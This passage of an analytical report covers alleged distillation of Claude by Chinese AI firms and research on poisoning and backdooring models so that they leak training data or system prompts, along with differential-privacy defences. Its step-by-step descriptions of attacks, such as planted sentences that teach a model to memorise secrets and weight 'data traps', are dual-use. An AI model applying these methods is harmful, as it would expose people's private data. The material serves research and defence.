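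US government agencies supported the accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". It calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic has more direct evidence of who sent the requests than of what the senders did with the replies. Its February post describes the evidence but does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Shared reseller networks make attribution harder. Anthropic says some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

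A company's staff may also use Claude for ordinary work. Anthropic says Alibaba used it both for distillation and to help build software for training models. The accused company's own training records would be the clearest proof of distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's replies to train three versions of its Qwen model, but Alibaba has not confirmed this.

At least one claim in the US agencies' advisory cannot be right as written. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, several months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions or a longer period, but the error makes the detailed lists less reliable.

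When a model names the wrong developer, it may have been trained on another model's outputs. Zheng and colleagues give this explanation for the 11 such models they found, five of which claimed to come from OpenAI. Some people take these mistakes as further evidence of distillation, but a developer could collect such outputs without querying the other model, because the web contains many copied chatbot conversations.

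The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond in September. China's government rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

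*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in Chinese state media, gives a fuller reply. It quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold back China's progress. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique. It objects to false accounts and unauthorised use, which Tian's point about common practice does not address.

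Critics also accuse the US companies of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on other people's work without permission. The criticism is relevant to whether the companies' complaint is fair, but not to whether the campaigns took place.

### How much ability does a student gain?

The number of exchanges does not show how much a student improved. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic could not give a precise figure. The US agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation was central to the companies' work, but a company can collect a lot of data and still owe most of its progress to its own research.

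Anthropic also says that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It says a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with both. These claims are plausible, but Anthropic competes with the accused firms and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips.

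A good independent test would train two copies of the same student model, one on the teacher's replies and the other on an equal amount of good data from elsewhere, then give both new tasks. The difference in their performance would measure what the teacher contributed. Comparing a finished Chinese model with Claude cannot measure this, because the two also differ in their data, design and computing power.

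How closely a distilled model seems to match its teacher also depends on the tasks used to compare them. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that distilled models could appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. But a distilled model trained on many problems like those in a benchmark may do well on it and still fall behind its teacher on unfamiliar tasks.

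Anthropic warns that models distilled from Claude are unlikely to keep its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as the classifiers that screen requests, are separate from the model and would not transfer. A distilled model might learn to refuse some requests if its training data included refusals, but a competitor can remove the refusals before training.

### Detection and rate limits

A single request used for distillation can look like any other. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one ability, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The US agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

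Resellers make these patterns harder to see. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. The customer conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded would be even harder to detect, because real people wrote them for ordinary reasons.

Limiting how many requests each account can make would not have stopped the campaigns reported in February. They averaged about

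16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account.

That is about 22 a day over a month, which many honest customers exceed. Alibaba's campaign was more concentrated, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A daily limit of 100 per account would have forced Alibaba to use about 30,000 accounts to keep up that pace, but it would also have stopped many programmers from using coding agents normally.

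Stricter identity checks would make false accounts more expensive, but genuine applicants would face more paperwork and delay. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for schools, security researchers and start-ups, which it says attackers exploited most. To look for patterns across accounts, the operator must keep and analyse customers' requests, which may conflict with promises of privacy.

None of these measures stops a company from buying saved conversations, since the buyer does not need an account with the operator. Anthropic says that resellers often record their customers' exchanges with US models and sell them as training data.

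### Altering the answers

The US agencies also advise AI companies to subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, so that the replies are less useful for training. This is a form of data poisoning in which the closed model's operator is the attacker. A distiller may not notice the altered replies, whereas a ban would prompt it to move to another account.

The main danger is to honest customers. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. A wrongly banned customer can appeal, but one who receives altered answers may not know that anything is wrong. If the alterations affect accuracy, that customer could get faulty code or bad advice.

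Distillers can also run quality tests on the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures, and the agencies say that Chinese companies already do. A program can run code or check the answer to a maths problem, so alterations that make those answers wrong are easy to filter out. Changes to style or reasoning are harder to catch, but they may also reduce the data's value less.

Hiding reasoning is less risky because it does not make any answer wrong. But it makes the model's work harder for customers to check. They see a conclusion and perhaps a summary, and cannot tell whether the summary leaves out a mistake.

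## Can poisoning make a model leak more?

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data and later query the model can make it reveal other people's data. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor, which made models repeat their prompts, revealed system prompts. Other attacks reveal training data the attacker has never seen. Researchers have demonstrated these attacks on image classifiers and on open language models with up to 14 billion parameters, in training runs they controlled.

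### Making one record stand out

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) begins with membership inference, which tests whether a certain record was in the training data. The attacker needs the model to behave differently depending on whether the record was there. Planting extra copies of the record does not help, because the model would then be trained on that record either way.

For example, suppose a simple classifier labels a picture by majority vote among the three most similar training pictures. The attacker has a picture of a ship and adds three examples to the training data: a copy labelled "ship", a copy labelled "truck", and a nearly identical picture labelled "truck".

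- If the original was in the data, the three closest pictures are the original and the two copies. Two of them say "ship", so the classifier answers "ship".
- If the original was not in the data, the three closest pictures are the attacker's own. Two of them say "truck", so the classifier answers "truck".

Mislabelled copies have a similar effect on neural networks, even though these do not count votes. The model learns the wrong label from the copies, so also training on the correctly labelled original, which contradicts them, changes the model noticeably. For one picture of a ship, an unpoisoned model was at least 99.98% confident in the right label whether or not it had trained on the picture. With 16 mislabelled copies, its confidence was 0.4% to 28.5% if it had trained on the original and at most 2.4% if it had not. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the model had trained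 on the original.

The researchers tested 250 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. They set the attack to wrongly flag only 0.1% of pictures that were not in the training data. Without poison, the attack identified 7% of the pictures that were in the training data, compared with 59% when eight mislabelled copies of each picture were added. The copies of a picture had to share one wrong label, because using several made the attack less effective than no poison.

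Poisoning reduced protection most for the records that were hardest to identify without it. For the hardest 5%, adding four mislabelled copies of a record raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning also reduced the attacker's need for "shadow models", which are similar models that the attacker trains with and without the record to learn what confidence to expect.

For this attack, the attacker must already have the record or something very like it. A variant can fill in a missing field. In a set of demographic records, 16 mislabelled copies raised the share of women the attack correctly identified as female from 1% to 30%, at the same rate of false alarms.

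### Extracting a secret number

Tramèr and colleagues also hid random six-digit numbers in the training data of small GPT-2 models, placing each number after a 125-token passage. The attacker knew the passage and ranked all one million possible numbers by how much more probable they were under the target model than under shadow models. Without poison, the attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the right number.

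The attacker then planted 64 copies of the passage followed by zeros. The model learned to predict zeros there, so the real number stood out more. This alone cut the guesses needed by a factor of about 3.5. The median fell to 230 guesses, a 39-fold improvement, only when the attacker also chose an unusual passage to precede the secret. An attacker might be able to choose that passage by designing the form in which people enter the secret, or by sending a message just before the victim types it.

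The ranking requires the model's probability for every candidate number, which many commercial APIs do not provide. But poison can also help an attacker who sees only the model's text output. *Combing for Credentials* (2022) studied models that suggest replies to messages. Queries to one model recovered about 15 email-and-password pairs when its training data was poisoned and none when it was not.

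### Teaching a model to memorise a later secret

Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Teach LLMs to Phish*, describe an attacker who does not know whose secret will appear in the data or what text will surround it. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker plants sentences that end with a made-up number, such as a false credit card number. The model learns to memorise numbers in this position.
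2. A company later trains the model on private data that contains a real number.
3. The attacker prompts the model with text like that before the real number, and the model completes it.

The researchers tested this mainly on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on company emails. With 50 planted sentences unrelated to the secret, a 12-digit number, the model reproduced the number exactly in about 10% of training runs. It never did so without the planted sentences. The success rate rose to 40% when the attacker knew that a short biography would precede the secret and planted a biography of Alexander Hamilton. Larger models were more vulnerable.

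Behaviour planted during pretraining could also persist. The researchers poisoned a model a third of the way through pretraining, trained it on clean text for 10,000 steps and then showed it the secret. It still revealed the secret about 30% of the time.

Other parts of the set-up favoured the attacker. The secret usually appeared twice, and the attacker could query the model immediately afterwards. After another 1,000 training steps on clean data, the success rate fell to zero. The poison also had to come before the secret in training. An outsider controls none of this timing, so the attack would probably succeed less often against a real company.

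### Tests on newer models

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tests a scenario in which a company fine-tunes a model on examples from many users. One of these users is an attacker who wants the questions that the others contributed. The attacker knows only the subject of those questions, such as mathematics, and sees only the model's text replies.

The attacker puts each poisoned question in two training examples. The first pairs the question with an ordinary answer. In the second, the prompt asks for a question on a topic, such as matrices, and the answer is the poisoned question. The model learns to answer such prompts with questions from its training data, including other people's questions.

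The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 5,040 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones. The share of other users' questions that it reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84%, or from roughly 120 questions to 445. Results varied widely, and on another dataset, 100 poisoned examples raised the rate for the 7-billion-parameter version only from 1.19% to 1.28%. The attack was also weaker when users controlled only their prompts and a chatbot wrote the replies.

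These rates count a question as recovered if any of about 40,000 outputs matched it. A real attacker would still have to work out which outputs were genuine. The questions came from public datasets of mathematics and coding problems, so the experiment did not measure leakage of personal details. Filtering gave little protection, since the best filter caught 39% of the poisoned examples and 63% of the examples it flagged were clean.

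*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan et al., 2026) describes an attack on particular secrets, such as the social security number after "SSN number for Alice is". The attacker plants examples with the same words but wrong numbers. Training on these would normally make the wrong numbers more likely, so the attacker puts a short string of tokens before each example, calculated so that training makes the wrong number less likely when the string is absent. The real number then stands out because similar numbers have become less likely.

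The researchers hid 100 secrets in the training data. After poisoning, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave each secret a probability above 50%, so a few queries would usually reveal it. GPT-2 Small did so for 57 secrets, and neither model did so for any without poisoning. The attack worked best with about 100 poisoned examples per secret, and using 500 or more weakened it. To calculate the strings, the attacker needs a substitute model with the same architecture as the target.

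Both teams fine-tuned open models themselves instead of attacking a company's service. A commercial service may have different filters, training settings and limits on contributions, so these success rates may not apply there.

### Tampered pretrained models

An attacker who supplies the pretrained model can capture fine-tuning data more directly, though this is model poisoning rather than data poisoning. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) built "data traps" that store a training example in the weights.

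A trap is a unit in the network with weights **w** and a constant *b*. The attacker sets them so that few inputs activate it. When an input **x** does, one training step changes the unit by

Δ**w** = −*ηg***x** and Δ*b* = −*ηg*

where *η* is the learning rate and *g* measures how the unit's output affects the error. Dividing Δ**w** by Δ*b* gives **x**. If the weights change by (−0.1, −0.35) and the constant by −0.5, the input was (0.2, 0.7). The attacker knows the original values and can calculate the changes from the finished model. If the trap works, the same step also switches the unit off, so later training does not overwrite the captured input.

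Feng and Tramèr reconstructed dozens of training examples from an image model and from BERT, a text model. They needed the fine-tuned weights, which a company running a closed model would not publish. When they could only query the model, their backdoors allowed perfect membership inference but recovered whole inputs only from simpler networks. They tested classifiers with every weight fine-tuned and did not test LoRA.

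A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), used tampered models to improve membership inference, including on models that generate text. It suggests that publishers release checksums (hashes of the model files), which would expose an altered copy of a trusted model but not tampering by the original publisher. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) recovers complete training samples through queries, but requires a compromised training environment. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a tampered model that leaks private data after a user combines it with other models.

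The main attacks require different access:

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | What the attacker knows | Access to the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference (Tramèr and colleagues) | Mislabelled copies of the record | The record, or one like it | Confidence scores |
| Secret number (Tramèr and colleagues) | 64 passages | Text before the secret | Token probabilities |
| Later secret (Panda and colleagues) | Tens of sentences | Little, though the type of text helps | Text replies |
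| Other users' questions (Furukawa and Oprea) | 50 to 200 examples | The subject | Text replies |
| Chosen secret (Al Mamun and colleagues) | About 100 examples per secret | Text before the secret, model architecture | Text replies |
| Data traps (Feng and Tramèr) | The pretrained model | Roughly what the data looks like | Weights |

### Using extraction to aim poison

Extraction could also help an attacker plan a poisoning attack, because the attacks above work better when the attacker knows more about the target. Panda and colleagues found that knowing what kind of text surrounds the secret could increase success up to fivefold. Al Mamun's attacker needs to know the target's architecture, and queries have revealed parts of some closed models' designs.

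None of these experiments first extracted information from a closed model and then used it to target poisoning, so what follows is inference. An attacker could plant a different invented word on each of several websites and later test a new model for those words with web search off. If the model's answers showed that it had learned a word, that would suggest that the developer had collected that site and that the page had passed its filters. The attacker could then place poison there before the next training run. But training on a word may leave no sign in the model's answers, and the developer may change its sources or filters in the meantime. The order of a tokeniser's merges is a much rougher guide because it does not identify the websites the developer used.

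### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Suppose two datasets, *D* and *D*′, differ in a single record. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

where *δ* is a very small number. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. For membership inference, the formula means that

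detection rate ≤ e^*ε* × false-alarm rate + *δ*

With differential privacy at *ε* = 1, no attack can identify more than 0.27% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, ignoring *δ*. Truth Serum's attack identified 59% without this protection. At *ε* = 10, the formula gives about 2,200%, so it doesn't limit how many members an attack can identify.

Differential privacy's guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one. The usual way to train a model with this guarantee, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total at every step. Poisoning with mislabelled copies of an example works by giving the original an unusually large effect on the model, which the cap prevents.

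The noise also makes it harder for the model to learn. In Al Mamun and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Small, the error on new text rose from 0.68 with almost no noise to 4.77 with *ε* at 10 (perplexities of about 2 and 118). The model became far worse even though an *ε* of 10 guarantees very little privacy. Other models or training settings might lose less.

A simpler defence caps the error each example can contribute, without adding noise. Tramèr and colleagues found that a moderate cap greatly weakened their attack on individual pictures, but ordinary membership inference still worked. A much stricter cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

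Al Mamun and colleagues show that adding a little noise is not enough to protect a secret, but their results do not show that their attack bypasses differential privacy, as they claim. The attack compares the model's error on each candidate secret with its error on similar numbers. The real secret ranked first only when *ε* was infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. With *ε* at 10, it scored below the average for the decoys.

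Some developers accept a large *ε* because real attacks usually reveal less than the formula allows. Feng and Tramèr showed that this is unsafe with an untrusted pretrained model, because their backdoor leaked nearly as much as the formula allows. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time, so if the same secret appears in ten records, its effective *ε* is ten times as large.
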